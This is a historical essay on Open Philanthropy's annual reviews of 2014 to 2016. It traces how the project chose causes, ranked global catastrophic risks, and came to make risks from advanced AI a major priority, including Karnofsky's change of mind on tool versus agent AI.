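# Open Philanthropy's annual reviews of 2014 to 2016 and how AI risk became a priority

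## How the project chose causes, and the goals it set for 2014

The Open Philanthropy Project was a grantmaking effort that began inside GiveWell, a US nonprofit that recommends charities with strong evidence of helping the world's poor. It later became an independent organisation called Open Philanthropy, which is now named Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and later Open Philanthropy's chief executive, launched the project in September 2011 as GiveWell Labs. *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2011) set out a plan to spend about a quarter of GiveWell's research time on giving opportunities of any form in any sector. Donors had pledged at least $1 million in advance for these opportunities.

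In 2011 GiveWell made contact with Good Ventures, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's new foundation, and by 2013 Tuna was taking part in the research. The two organisations assessed possible grants together and Good Ventures made the final decision, but GiveWell kept the option of approaching other donors when they disagreed.

GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. In March, GiveWell had explained that its own reputation rested on thoroughness and extensive evidence, whereas Labs was meant to find bold, high-risk opportunities for major philanthropists, and a controversial grant could damage GiveWell's brand. Outsiders also found it hard to see that GiveWell and Good Ventures were equal partners in something called GiveWell Labs. In *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, Karnofsky (2014) wrote that "Open" meant both open to many possible focus areas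 and open about the work. For the time being, the project was only a brand, and everyone who worked on it was still part of GiveWell or Good Ventures.

### The annual review

GiveWell already assessed itself in public once a year. In one early self-evaluation, it set a paragraph on where it had stood in February 2011 beside a paragraph on its progress since. The project's own reviews followed this pattern. Each spring Karnofsky quoted the previous year's goals, reported what had become of them and announced new ones, often warning that a goal was a "stretch goal", one with a substantial probability of failure. In the review of 2014, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project*, published on 12 March 2015, he quoted the previous year's main goal in full and acknowledged that the project had not delivered it as first envisioned. The next two reviews, Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for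 2016* and Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, also quote the earlier plans and compare them with the results.

A reader can therefore check the score against the original wording. The warnings about failure are harder to check, because "substantial probability" is not a number and neither success nor failure can prove it wrong.

When Karnofsky reviewed 2013, he had only one target from that year's plan to assess, which was that staff should spend more research time on Labs than on GiveWell's traditional work. They had not done so. GiveWell attributed this to hiring more people than expected and to Labs work being too exploratory for junior employees. It added that the people it had in mind when it set the target did spend most of their hours on Labs.

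### From charities to causes

GiveWell had begun by looking for the best charities. Labs first switched to looking for the best projects, because a large institution such as a university may house one research group worth funding alongside much that is not. By May 2013 it had switched again, to looking for the best causes. GiveWell (2013) defined a cause as a set of problems or opportunities where the people and organisations involved are likely to interact with each other, and where evaluating many of those people and organisations requires knowledge of overlapping subjects. A person can therefore specialise in a cause. Someone who knows the malaria field can quickly judge a new malaria project, but that knowledge is of almost no help in judging a proposal about open science.

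The staff had come to this approach through experience. When they tried to evaluate the Cochrane Collaboration, which compiles reviews of medical evidence and whose work they knew well, they found they first had to survey the field's other funders. In less familiar areas, their opinion of a proposal swung with each new piece of information.

The staff had also found that funders tend not to hear about giving opportunities until they commit to a cause. GiveWell's *The importance of committing to causes* (2014) gives the example of criminal justice reform. Once the staff told Steven Teles, a political scientist who advised them, that they meant to make some initial grants, he put them in touch with two researchers who each wanted funding. A team at the Pew Charitable Trusts also turned out to be looking for money, which had not come up in its first conversation with the staff. GiveWell called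 this "giving to learn", and used it to defend making grants before it had finished comparing causes. Robert Wiblin commented under the post that a funder who must commit in order to learn has to make a high-stakes decision with little information.

### Three tests and three depths of study

To choose where to commit, the staff asked of each cause what the problem was, what could be done about it and who else was working on it. By May 2014 these questions had become three tests, which Karnofsky, in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, spelled out for political causes:

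- *Importance*: how much humanitarian benefit a small, medium or large victory would bring.
- *Tractability*: what the prospects of such a victory are in the short or long term.
- *Crowdedness*: how much of the existing advocacy already pushes for similar goals, and whether there are gaps to fill. Later posts turn this test round and call it neglectedness.

Karnofsky acknowledged that the results were coarse. The staff thought they could sort policy areas into enormously important, reasonably important and relatively unimportant, but had limited confidence even in that. The tests also overlapped. Judging how much a victory would be worth requires some idea of which victories are possible, and a newcomer has more hope of changing things in a field with large gaps. The project therefore compared causes rather than adding up their scores. It looked for causes that clearly stood out on one test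 and held up well on the other two against rivals that stood out on the same one.

The project investigated causes at three levels of depth. A shallow investigation took about 20 hours. Karnofsky explained in the recorded *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013) that a staff member would talk to two or three people who knew the field, read what they sent and write up the conventional wisdom. A medium-depth investigation put the same questions to around 30 people over several months, which reduced the risk of hearing only from an unrepresentative few. Deep investigations would involve making grants. Karnofsky wrote in *Deep Investigations of New Causes* (2013) that these would ideally have a program officer working full-time on one cause, but the project had no generalist to spare and nobody it was ready to hire. In the meantime it would try consultants, working groups and exploratory grants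 of around $100,000, with much less vetting than GiveWell normally required. Staff time was scarcer than money, since fifty such projects in a year would cost $5 million, a fraction of one percent of what Good Ventures expected to give away over its lifetime.

In the same recorded conversation, Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, criticised this order of work. He argued for much more research into the long-run effects of things like poverty relief and faster technological progress, because much of a cause's value might lie there. Karnofsky agreed that these questions were very important but doubted that anyone could make progress on them. He could not imagine dropping a promising and uncrowded cause because a rough calculation about the next several thousand years favoured another. By contrast, he thought that whether other philanthropists had already filled a field was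 "a very answerable question", and in some ways his favourite. That preference gave an advantage to causes that almost nobody funded, even when their importance was guesswork.

In May 2013 the staff had a list of about 100 causes they could study at the shallow level. By the end of the year they had done 19 shallow and 2 medium-depth investigations, mostly on US policy or global catastrophic risks. Karnofsky (2013), in *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)*, described much of the work as "learning how to learn" and said the staff often picked causes because they had a workable plan and a suitable person for studying them. The causes they studied were therefore not necessarily the best candidates.

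### The goals of March 2014

Those two categories were the ones the staff now felt they knew how to investigate, and the top goal for 2014 was to make "substantial commitments" to causes within both. GiveWell had not fully settled on a definition, but a commitment would probably mean at least one staff member spending much of their time on the cause, a plan to continue for multiple years, and readiness to spend $5–30 million a year. The project thought it could manage perhaps one to three causes at most in each category at that level. These ranges implied anything from two causes and $10 million a year in total to six causes and $180 million.

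To reach the goal, the staff planned to finish enough shallow and medium-depth studies to feel that they had looked near-comprehensively at both categories, investigate the leading contenders deeply and rank them, and recruit people to find grants in the causes they chose. Karnofsky called all this a stretch goal, said there was "no precision" in the estimate that a year would be enough, and acknowledged that the ranking alone might run into 2015. He hoped the project would reach a point like the one GiveWell had reached around the end of 2009, when it first had concrete recommendations that it could defend and others could criticize.

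The project's secondary goal was to understand scientific research and foreign aid by the start of 2015 as well as it already understood the first two fields, so that it could aim for commitments there by the end of that year. In science, it had only just begun trying out advisers. In foreign aid, despite GiveWell's experience with charities, the staff did not yet know how a large, flexible funder should judge a cause as broad as malaria control.

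### Ranking the catastrophic risks

Alexander Berger, who had led most of the investigations, published a provisional ranking of global catastrophic risks in June 2014. He defined these as risks bad enough to worsen humanity's very long-term course, from a dramatic slowdown in rising living standards to extinction. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, he wrote that the category as a whole did well on importance and crowdedness. Insurers and governments tend to neglect very unlikely events, and the future generations who would gain most from prevention cannot hold anyone to account. The category did badly on tractability, since people have little experience of such events and a funder would struggle to know whether its money had made any difference. He judged that the first two outweighed the third.

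Within the category he placed human-made risks above natural ones. His general argument was that modern humans have survived natural hazards for several hundred thousand years. If natural hazards had carried a 10% chance of extinction in every 10,000 years, the chance of surviving 300,000 years, or thirty such periods, would have been 0.9^30, or about 4%. Since the species did survive, the background risk is probably lower than that. Even this rate, which is probably too high, comes to only about 0.1% per century, much less than the 1% or more that Berger thought possible for his leading contenders over the next 50 to 100 years. There is no comparable record of survival for nuclear weapons or biotechnology, which are only decades old.

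Berger himself noted that the argument is subject to anthropic bias. Only a species that has survived can examine its record, so the record would look reassuring whatever the odds had been. The argument also applies only to extinction, while his definition included lesser disasters from which people might have recovered. He therefore checked it against particular hazards. A US National Research Council report put the chance of an asteroid impact large enough for a possible global catastrophe at 1 in 700,000 per year, or about 1 in 7,000 per century. NASA had tracked 93% of the asteroids of that size and found none on course to hit, which lowers the chance to roughly 1 in 100,000 per century. Volcanoes fit the pattern less well. Berger could say only that the chance of an eruption causing major crop failures was below 1% per century, and the main reason against choosing the cause was that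 nobody could prevent an eruption or reliably predict one.

In the comments on the GiveWell version of the post, a reader named Chris Corliss objected that by the same logic, humanity should face little danger of destroying itself. Berger replied that potentially destructive technologies are several orders of magnitude younger than humanity, so our species' long survival is weak evidence about the danger they pose.

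The project then ruled out two of the best-known human-made dangers because they were too crowded with other funders. US philanthropists were spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and, as far as Berger could tell, tens of millions on nuclear security. He knew of no other catastrophic risk that received more than single-digit millions.

Biosecurity came first. It covered both natural pandemics, a present threat, and engineered pathogens, a growing one. The US government had spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012, but Berger knew of only one US foundation then active in the field. Research on geoengineering and how to govern it came second. Geoengineering here mainly meant schemes to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The staff could identify about $10 million a year in funding for this research worldwide. Berger took seriously the worry that it might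 weaken efforts to cut emissions, and said the aim was better information and governance, whether or not that made anyone more likely to use the technology. It was still unclear exactly what a philanthropist should fund in either cause.

### A disagreement in print

AI was a tentative third. The project had not yet written up its shallow investigation, and Berger was not confident that the cause belonged above others he had left off the list. He thought most academic AI researchers saw no substantial risk in the rapid development of powerful autonomous agents, and he was inclined to defer to them. He remained interested because he had never seen credible researchers make a rigorous public case for that lack of concern. Paying for such an assessment could be valuable even if it confirmed the majority view. He guessed that any funding for AI would be lower than for the other two causes.

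In a note directly below this, Karnofsky wrote that he thought the cause more promising "to a fairly substantial degree". He had written sceptically on the subject in 2012, and his May 2013 list of the most worrying catastrophes, in Open Philanthropy's *Possible global catastrophic risks*, mentioned AI only in passing, beside nuclear and biological weapons. He now accepted that expert opinion was a reason to think little preparation was worth doing yet, but he thought the stakes justified work even with a fairly low probability of having any effect. He wanted to know whether the field was quiet because of "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or because people were failing to act when action might well help. He guessed the latter, and hoped to make AI a priority if he was right.

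Much therefore depended on what the experts believed and why. The main source was a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had convened in 2008. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman, reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that there was overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about large-scale loss of control. But they also reported a shared sense that more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable.

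Nick Beckstead, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who would join the project's staff that December, answered Berger in the comments with figures from a survey then still unpublished, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). Of the 100 most cited AI researchers, 29 had replied. Their median estimate was 5% for a transition from human-level to superintelligent AI within two years, and 10% for an existential catastrophe from superintelligence. Beckstead multiplied the two to get 0.5%, thought the product more likely to understate the researchers' implied estimate than to overstate it, and called a risk of that size substantial. (A product of two medians is not strictly the median of anyone's combined view, but it gives the scale.)

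Berger trusted the panel more than a survey with a 29% response rate, and suspected that people are reluctant to give odds of 1,000 to 1 even against things they consider very unlikely. Yet he granted that his summary of expert opinion allowed for probabilities that, if correct, were high enough to justify the project's concern. If researchers who call a risk small may mean one in two hundred, deferring to them does not settle whether a philanthropist should act. The question to answer is then Karnofsky's, about the reasons for inaction. The panel's evidence was also becoming dated. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman, the panel's co-chair, described a change of sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers five years after the panel, mainly because machine perception was starting to work.

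None of this had changed the project's plans by the autumn. In *Update on Open Philanthropy Project*, published on 30 October 2014, Karnofsky (2014) named biosecurity and geoengineering as the top contenders among catastrophic risks. Howie Lempel, who was taking over the work on these risks while Berger turned to US policy, was studying both in relatively high depth, and preliminary grants were possible. In US policy the leading candidates were criminal justice reform and labour mobility, the easing of limits on where people may work. Karnofsky still hoped to commit to causes in both categories by the end of December, but saw a reasonable chance of being a couple of months late. He listed AI only among the "potential contenders", several risks still being investigated in less depth.

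## The review of 2014, and the year AI risk moved up the list

By the end of January 2015, a month later than Karnofsky had hoped, the staff had largely stopped comparing causes and begun looking for people to hire and grants to make. Six weeks later, in GiveWell's review of 2014, Karnofsky went through the goals from March 2014, most of which the project had missed.

### Scoring the goals

The project had not made any of the substantial commitments that were its main goal. Karnofsky attributed this mostly to a change of mind about what committing should involve. The project would now keep a longer list of priority causes and spend heavily on one only if it also offered an outstanding grant or person to hire. It had not yet hired any specialists.

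The change came partly from experience in US policy, where some causes turned out to need a full-time expert much more than others. GiveWell explained that in criminal justice reform, a funder could support many kinds of organisations and work on anything from state legislation to local experiments. In land use reform and labour mobility, so few people shared the project's aims that the staff could not imagine enough useful work to fill a full-time job.

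Shortly before the review, the project published companion posts on its two main categories, and both were less critical than the review. In GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* on catastrophic risks, the staff wrote that they had "fulfilled the spirit" of the goal about a month late. In the review, Karnofsky wrote "We have not delivered". Both assessments rest on the same facts. The staff had finished many investigations and knew which causes they preferred, but in the 2014 plan that research was only a step towards commitments, so Karnofsky's assessment fits the original wording better. The public record of the research was also incomplete, since the plan had included writing up the reasons for narrowing the field, and most of the new investigations were still unpublished.

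The posts also set different goals for the next six months. In the review, Karnofsky hoped to make at least one major grant or specialised hire in each of the two categories, and called this a stretch goal. In the companion posts, the goal for each category was to be "in the late stages" of at least one big bet, meaning a grant of $5 million or more or a full-time hire. The staff considered this moderately likely and promised to focus on fewer causes if they failed. The companion goal was easier to meet, because a funder can be in the late stages of a hire and never make it. The staff quoted this goal when they checked their progress in September.

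The secondary goal, on scientific research and foreign aid, failed outright. Karnofsky had spent substantial time with six junior scientific advisers, partly to find out whether diseases of the poor such as malaria and tuberculosis are underfunded. The scientists he most wanted to hear from were often reluctant to talk, or to be candid about what deserved money, whereas many policy experts see educating the public as part of their job. He also said he was "well behind where I'd like to be" in basic knowledge of scientific research. All this work concerned biomedicine. The project had not begun to explore funding computer science or machine learning, although its staff were by then forming a view of the dangers of AI.

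Karnofsky's main goal for 2015 was to set clear priorities within science, again as a stretch goal. He freed some time by postponing the project's work on global health, because donors who cared most about that already had GiveWell's top charities and he was not highly confident that the project would find anything better. Publication had also fallen behind because the staff had put investigating ahead of writing. The goal was only that the backlog be no worse at the end of 2015 than it was in March.

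The project was still very small. Five of GiveWell's 18 full-time staff worked mainly on it, and for most of 2013 only Karnofsky and Berger had given it much of their time.

### The ranking of March 2015

Among the catastrophic risks, the top priority was to hire someone for biosecurity. The staff considered biological risks the most threatening on their list, "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence". The work also suited a specialist, because it involved comparing measures against near-term and long-term threats and choosing among grantees ranging from local to intergovernmental bodies. The staff thought the Ebola outbreak in West Africa might draw new money into the field, but they would be surprised if other funders soon took up most of the promising work.

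AI was in a second tier, with geoengineering, geomagnetic storms (solar disturbances that can damage power grids) and work on several risks at once. GiveWell put a cause in this tier if it threatened massive global disruption within a century and probably had useful work that nobody was funding, but did not yet justify a full-time person.

This was already a large change from June 2014, when Berger had doubted whether AI belonged above causes he had left off his list. The staff now called it "highly important and worthy of investment". Their remaining doubt was about crowdedness, because they did not know what would be left for another funder to do. In January, Elon Musk had promised $10 million for research on the subject to the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run nonprofit in Boston concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Two of the main organisations already in the field had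 budgets of about $1 million a year each, so the gift equalled five years of their combined spending.

### Why Karnofsky had been a sceptic

Karnofsky traced his change of mind in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he made public in September 2016. He had first met the argument about AI in 2007, through people around the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They worried that a very powerful AI might have objectives that conflict with human values, and that its makers could not assume otherwise. Karnofsky calls this the value alignment problem. He found the idea fascinating and thought it deserved more attention than it was getting. But he felt unqualified to judge it, and he gave the most weight to the fact that almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed the Institute's views.

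Karnofsky told readers of the GiveWell blog in June 2010 that he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors, but that he planned to learn more and might change his mind "in either direction". Learning more did not improve his opinion at first. In February 2011 he asked the Institute's representatives to list everything they were doing. The first item in his notes (Karnofsky, 2011) is a plan for a panel of experts to interpret research on subjects such as nutrition.

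Karnofsky made his fullest criticism in 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which distinguished "tool" AI from "agent" AI. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given their data. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool displays the result in a form people can understand, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives, and a person decides what to do. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, but is not designed to trick the driver into taking it.

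Practically all existing software can run as a tool, so Karnofsky thought a very advanced AI should be able to as well. He thought such a tool would be far safer than the agent with carefully designed goals that the Institute had in mind. He put the chance of disaster from such an agent above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's leading thinker, had argued earlier that even a program that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* he classed Karnofsky's tools as "planning Oracles". Karnofsky had already tried to rule out that reading. He thought of an oracle as an agent that its makers either lock up or give the goal of answering helpfully, whereas a tool would have no goals.

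Karnofsky believed at the time that any really important topic would have a community of recognised experts. If those experts ignored the Institute, he reasoned, they probably had strong counterarguments that they had not bothered to state. His best guess was that these counterarguments were based on the difference between tools and agents.

He also had complaints about the organisation, including a 2009 theft of $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had not answered in clear writing. By 2015 Muehlhauser was a research analyst at GiveWell.

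### How he changed his mind

If AI researchers had good unstated reasons for their lack of concern, asking or provoking them should have brought those reasons out, but Karnofsky heard none over the next three years. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the Institute's questions or feared looking unserious, without necessarily having concrete reasons to dismiss the risk. In early 2014 the project also consulted senior computer scientists, including Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich.

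The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before publication and thought its message very similar to the Institute's, though more carefully put. He would have "strongly predicted" that AI researchers would ignore or pan it, but it drew a great deal of praise, and Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. He saw no AI researcher make an argument like his own about tools and agents, and friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

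The project paused its investigation until the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico on 2–5 January 2015. Lempel attended with Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student who advised the project. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers included the founders of DeepMind and Google's director of research. They also included Horvitz and Selman, whose 2008 panel had been Berger's main evidence that experts were not worried. Selman spoke alongside Bostrom and Musk in a session on whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction". In an open letter after the conference, prominent researchers called for more work on keeping AI "robust and beneficial".

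The guests were not a random sample of the profession. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to MIRI, helped pay for the event, and its rules kept the talks private unless speakers agreed to share them. The letter was also so broad that a researcher could sign it without believing in Bostrom's scenarios. Karnofsky acknowledged this and drew a more limited conclusion, that he had been wrong to suspect strong hidden counterarguments. A gathering of sympathetic people is weak evidence of average opinion, but it does support his conclusion. Several of the field's leading figures were there, and if a decisive objection had been widely known among them, someone would probably have raised it.

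Another reason for the change was that Karnofsky had learned more about deep learning, which trains large neural networks, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Reinforcement learning seemed to him to make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. His idea of a safe tool also depended on people being able to see how a program reaches its results, which both methods seemed to make very hard. He still saw some potential in tools, but thought they were more likely to prove infeasible than he had previously believed.

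### What the silence of experts can show

In his summary of the account in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on risks from advanced AI. The subject mixes technical and social questions and belongs to no particular branch of computer science. In the full account, he drew the general lesson that he would be less ready to treat a lack of expert endorsement as evidence that an argument is invalid. When an odd-sounding idea failed to catch on, he would also ask for less proof that people had neglected it rather than refuted it.

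This reasoning is sound, but it only removes an objection, without supplying evidence that the risk is real. Suppose the arguments alone would persuade someone that there is a 20% chance of serious danger, and the experts' silence then lowers that estimate to 2%. If this person then learns that the experts never looked into the question, they should return to 20% and go no higher. A neglected cause is more attractive to a philanthropist because the first dollars may achieve more, but only if the cause is important.

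Open Philanthropy's staff admitted in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a shallow investigation from 2015, that they did not know what the signatories of the open letter had meant to support. If the signatories were worried about losing control of advanced AI, the staff took that as a reason to worry too. If they were not, the staff inferred from their signing without comment that they had not engaged with the question, and took that as a reason to "err on the side of being concerned". Both readings therefore favoured action. The signatories could have weakened the case by publishing good reasons for being unconcerned, so the argument is not quite circular. But inattention among experts is a reason to fund more thinking about a risk, and is little evidence of how large the risk is.

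The staff's search for opponents gave them better evidence. They approached senior computer scientists, sent people to the conference and read an online debate about Bostrom's book, and they found the arguments against preparing largely unconvincing. Failing to find strong opposing arguments should raise confidence somewhat, but this evidence is weaker because the staff judged the arguments themselves, with a few advisers, chiefly Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the Chinese technology company Baidu. To their credit, the staff also published a list of doubts. Nobody knew when such AI would arrive, narrower systems might transform the world first, and tools could still come before agents, as Karnofsky had argued in 2012.

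Karnofsky also acknowledged the influence of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible through careful reasoning. He had once thought that many of its members reached strange conclusions from thin arguments. By 2016 he thought their early concern about AI showed real insight. This raised his opinion of them, which made him readier to trust their arguments about AI. He said that his changes of view had driven one another, which is a reason for caution because a single judgement about AI can end up counting twice. He also conceded that AI was "far from a settled case", so it was an uncertain precedent for trusting the movement on other subjects. He shared a house with Beckstead, who had close ties to the movement, but thought his social circle was a relatively minor factor.

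Under the heading "To what extent was I mistaken?", Karnofsky asked whether he should have, and easily could have, changed his mind sooner, or had clung to his views out of stubbornness, faulty logic or a wish to avoid low-status company. He knew of no good way to tell, but neither felt true to him. He thought new observations had changed his mind, and that his current views might be at least as flawed as the old ones. His answer rests on introspection, and he was a little generous to himself about how quickly he could have changed his mind. His 2012 theory was about what AI researchers privately thought, and he could have tested much of it then by asking more of them.

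### The grant to the Future of Life Institute

The worry about crowding led the project to its first large piece of work on AI. The Future of Life Institute had invited researchers to apply for about $6 million of Musk's money, and roughly 300 applicants asked for a total of nearly $100 million. This showed that many academics wanted funding for such work, but not that all their projects deserved it. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Lempel and Amodei read the first-round applications and concluded that $6 million would leave promising ones without funding. Around May the project told the Institute to expect at least $1 million. Project representatives then sat in on the expert review panel in late June, concentrating on the proposals that extra money would affect. They settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had judged to be among the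 strongest.

The programme supported 37 projects, on topics ranging from how an AI system could learn people's preferences by observing them to the economic effects of AI. The staff thought it very unlikely that the programme would have funded the additional projects without their support, but fairly likely that some of those projects would have found money elsewhere. They cared as much about the field as about the projects. This was the first formal call for proposals on the subject, and they feared that rejecting good academics would permanently discourage them from working on it.

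The staff also reported difficulties. The Institute wanted the project's money as well as its advice, and its estimate of the number of high-quality applications had led the staff to expect significantly more very strong ones than they found. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, possibly because finalists had heard that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance. The staff suspected that this was partly why deep learning was under-represented, although it was one of the developments that had changed Karnofsky's mind. They did not expect to be able to judge confidently whether the projects had succeeded.

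GiveWell disclosed many personal ties to the applicants. Five applicants had links to Beckstead's former employer, the Future of Humanity Institute, and one was a paid adviser to the project and a friend of several staff. MIRI submitted two proposals, and its new director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Some overlap was hard to avoid in such a small field, but it meant that the project relied on the judgement of friends of its staff as well as paying for their work. Open Philanthropy later published the account of the grant on its own website without these disclosures.

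### The September check

In September 2015 the staff reported on their six-month goals. US policy was ahead of its goal, which was to be in the late stages of one big bet. Chloe Cockburn had started full-time in late August, leading the project's work on criminal justice reform, and Lewis Bollard had accepted an offer, subject to a work visa, to lead its work on the treatment of animals in industrial agriculture. Science was going badly, and the staff thought it very unlikely that they would meet their science goal for the year. The project's new website, planned for April, would now launch by the end of the year if all went well.

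The results on catastrophic risks were mixed. The project had neither hired anyone nor made a grant of $5 million. The staff suggested that the grant to the Future of Life Institute was a big bet "in some sense", because they had seen it as a major opportunity and spent a great deal of time on it, but they acknowledged that it was too small to meet their own definition. GiveWell called the progress "suboptimal in hindsight". The staff believed they could have recommended the same grant with less work and used the time saved to look for a biosecurity specialist, which had been their top priority in March.

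Working on the grant had nevertheless changed their plans. In March they had thought the AI field had too little activity to occupy a full-time person. By September interest and the number of projects were growing so fast that they thought the cause might need a specialist. They had engaged a contractor, a possible future program officer, to study the field in more depth, and AI was now a top priority alongside the biosecurity search. They hoped to settle both within six months.

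## The review of 2015, and the case for making AI risk a major priority

Karnofsky reported in the review of 2015 that Open Philanthropy had found people for both causes. Daniel Dewey, who had been studying the AI field as a contractor, had become a full-time employee, and a candidate had accepted the biosecurity job. The review came out on 29 April 2016, seven weeks later in the year than the previous one. Open Philanthropy had warned of a delay in February.

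### A year of hiring

At the beginning of 2015, six people spent more than half their time on the project: Karnofsky, Tuna, Berger, Lempel, Beckstead (newly hired) and David Roodman, who wrote in-depth literature reviews. The team had since roughly doubled, and Karnofsky called this growth the "main output for the year". Cockburn, Bollard and Dewey were program officers, each responsible for one cause. Helen Toner and Nicole Ross led the processing and writing up of grants. Muehlhauser helped choose causes in the social sciences, and Beckstead in the life sciences. Two scientific advisers, Daniel Martin-Alarcon and Chris Somerville, planned to start full-time later in 2016, and a third had an offer. Managing new staff took so much time that Karnofsky planned to slow hiring until they could work more independently.

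He judged that the project had "mostly accomplished" its goals for 2015, although it had cut back its science plans mid-year. That is fair for US policy, since the staff had aimed for the late stages of one big bet and had hired two people. Hiring someone for biosecurity had been the top priority among catastrophic risks since March 2015, but the candidate accepted only about a year later, shortly before the review.

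The verdict fits science less well. Open Philanthropy's main goal for the year had been to set clear priorities in science. *Our Updated Agenda for Science Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2015) explained that this meant a ranked list of focus areas, with goals for hiring and grantmaking. A year later there was no such list. GiveWell reported in September that the staff had not found a way to do a shallow investigation of a scientific field, because every field took a great deal of work from both generalists and scientific advisers. The staff had made partial progress on five subjects, including malaria and life extension, but had published on only one, alternatives to animal products.

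In the text of the review, Karnofsky wrote that the project had "initially hoped" to set these priorities. The words "main goal" appear only in a footnote. He had called it a stretch goal from the start, and it was sensible to drop a plan in September that was not working. But "mostly accomplished" therefore describes progress on the goals as the staff had revised them. Against the goals of March 2015, the project beat one, reached one late and missed the main one. Beckstead (2017), in *Update on Investigating Neglected Goals in Biological Research*, later gave a different deadline, the end of 2016.

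### From building capacity to making grants

For 2016, Karnofsky changed the goal to making grants in the most outstanding causes the project had found. The staff had never concentrated on grantmaking, and he thought the experience would teach them whom to hire next. Their managers also had no time for more recruits. He expected other philanthropists to adopt similar methods in the future, so good opportunities the project funded now were less likely than later ones to be those someone else would have funded.

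This last point was a reason to move quickly only if the project could already tell which causes were outstanding. Karnofsky thought the project had "reasonably good context" for judging this. The staff had begun to make very rough estimates of the good done per dollar in criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, but he admitted that they were a long way from a systematic way to compare causes.

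He hoped to recommend at least $10 million in grants in each of three areas: biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare. Grants made since late 2015 would count toward the last two targets. He guessed that Berger's other work, on subjects such as macroeconomic policy, would add about $10 million. These targets were much easier to check than being "in the late stages" of a big bet, although they measure how much money is granted rather than how much good it does.

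AI had no spending target. Karnofsky thought large grants were possible, but the main goal was to lay the groundwork for later ones. He did not say how to judge after a year whether that groundwork had been laid.

### What "major priority" meant

Dewey had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, and would now spend all his time on AI. Karnofsky judged that one specialist would not be enough in the first year, so he and Beckstead would both put in significant time and other staff would add smaller amounts. He expected "major opportunity costs", because he and Beckstead were generalists and would have less time for choosing causes, comparing the value of different grants and improving the project's write-ups. Karnofsky had made science the main goal for 2015, when AI was a second-tier cause. He set no science goal for 2016, partly because the advisers had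 yet to arrive and partly because senior generalists would be busy with AI.

On 6 May, a week after the review, Karnofsky published the argument for this decision in two posts. In Open Philanthropy's *The Philanthropic Opportunity*, he called AI a larger "bet" than the project was making on any other focus area, in senior staff time more than money. He normally preferred causes with shovel-ready grants, which have an identified recipient and take little staff time to investigate, but he saw few in AI. The project would formally review the allocation in about a year. The following year, Dewey (2017) told an audience in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that the cause was taking a lot of senior staff time.

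Open Philanthropy had made the general case for such bets in April, in *Hits-Based Giving*. It compared philanthropy to businesses in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures, and said it was open to work that was more than 90% likely to fail. One example of such a success was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which helped bring about the Green Revolution, which increased harvests in poor countries. Karnofsky acknowledged in a footnote that such successes are easier to remember than the failures.

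### Importance, and a forecast for 20 years

The argument for importance starts from a definition. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He listed three developments that would probably qualify:

- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to cause such a change.
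- AI systems that could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages.
- An AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that became the main cause of such a change itself.

A system could meet this definition while lacking many human abilities, so the term covers more than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence".

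Karnofsky estimated the probability of transformative AI within 20 years as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". He meant that he was fairly confident the most thorough investigation possible would produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident it would produce at least 1%. If he had thought the probability negligible, AI would still have been a focus area, but a lower priority.

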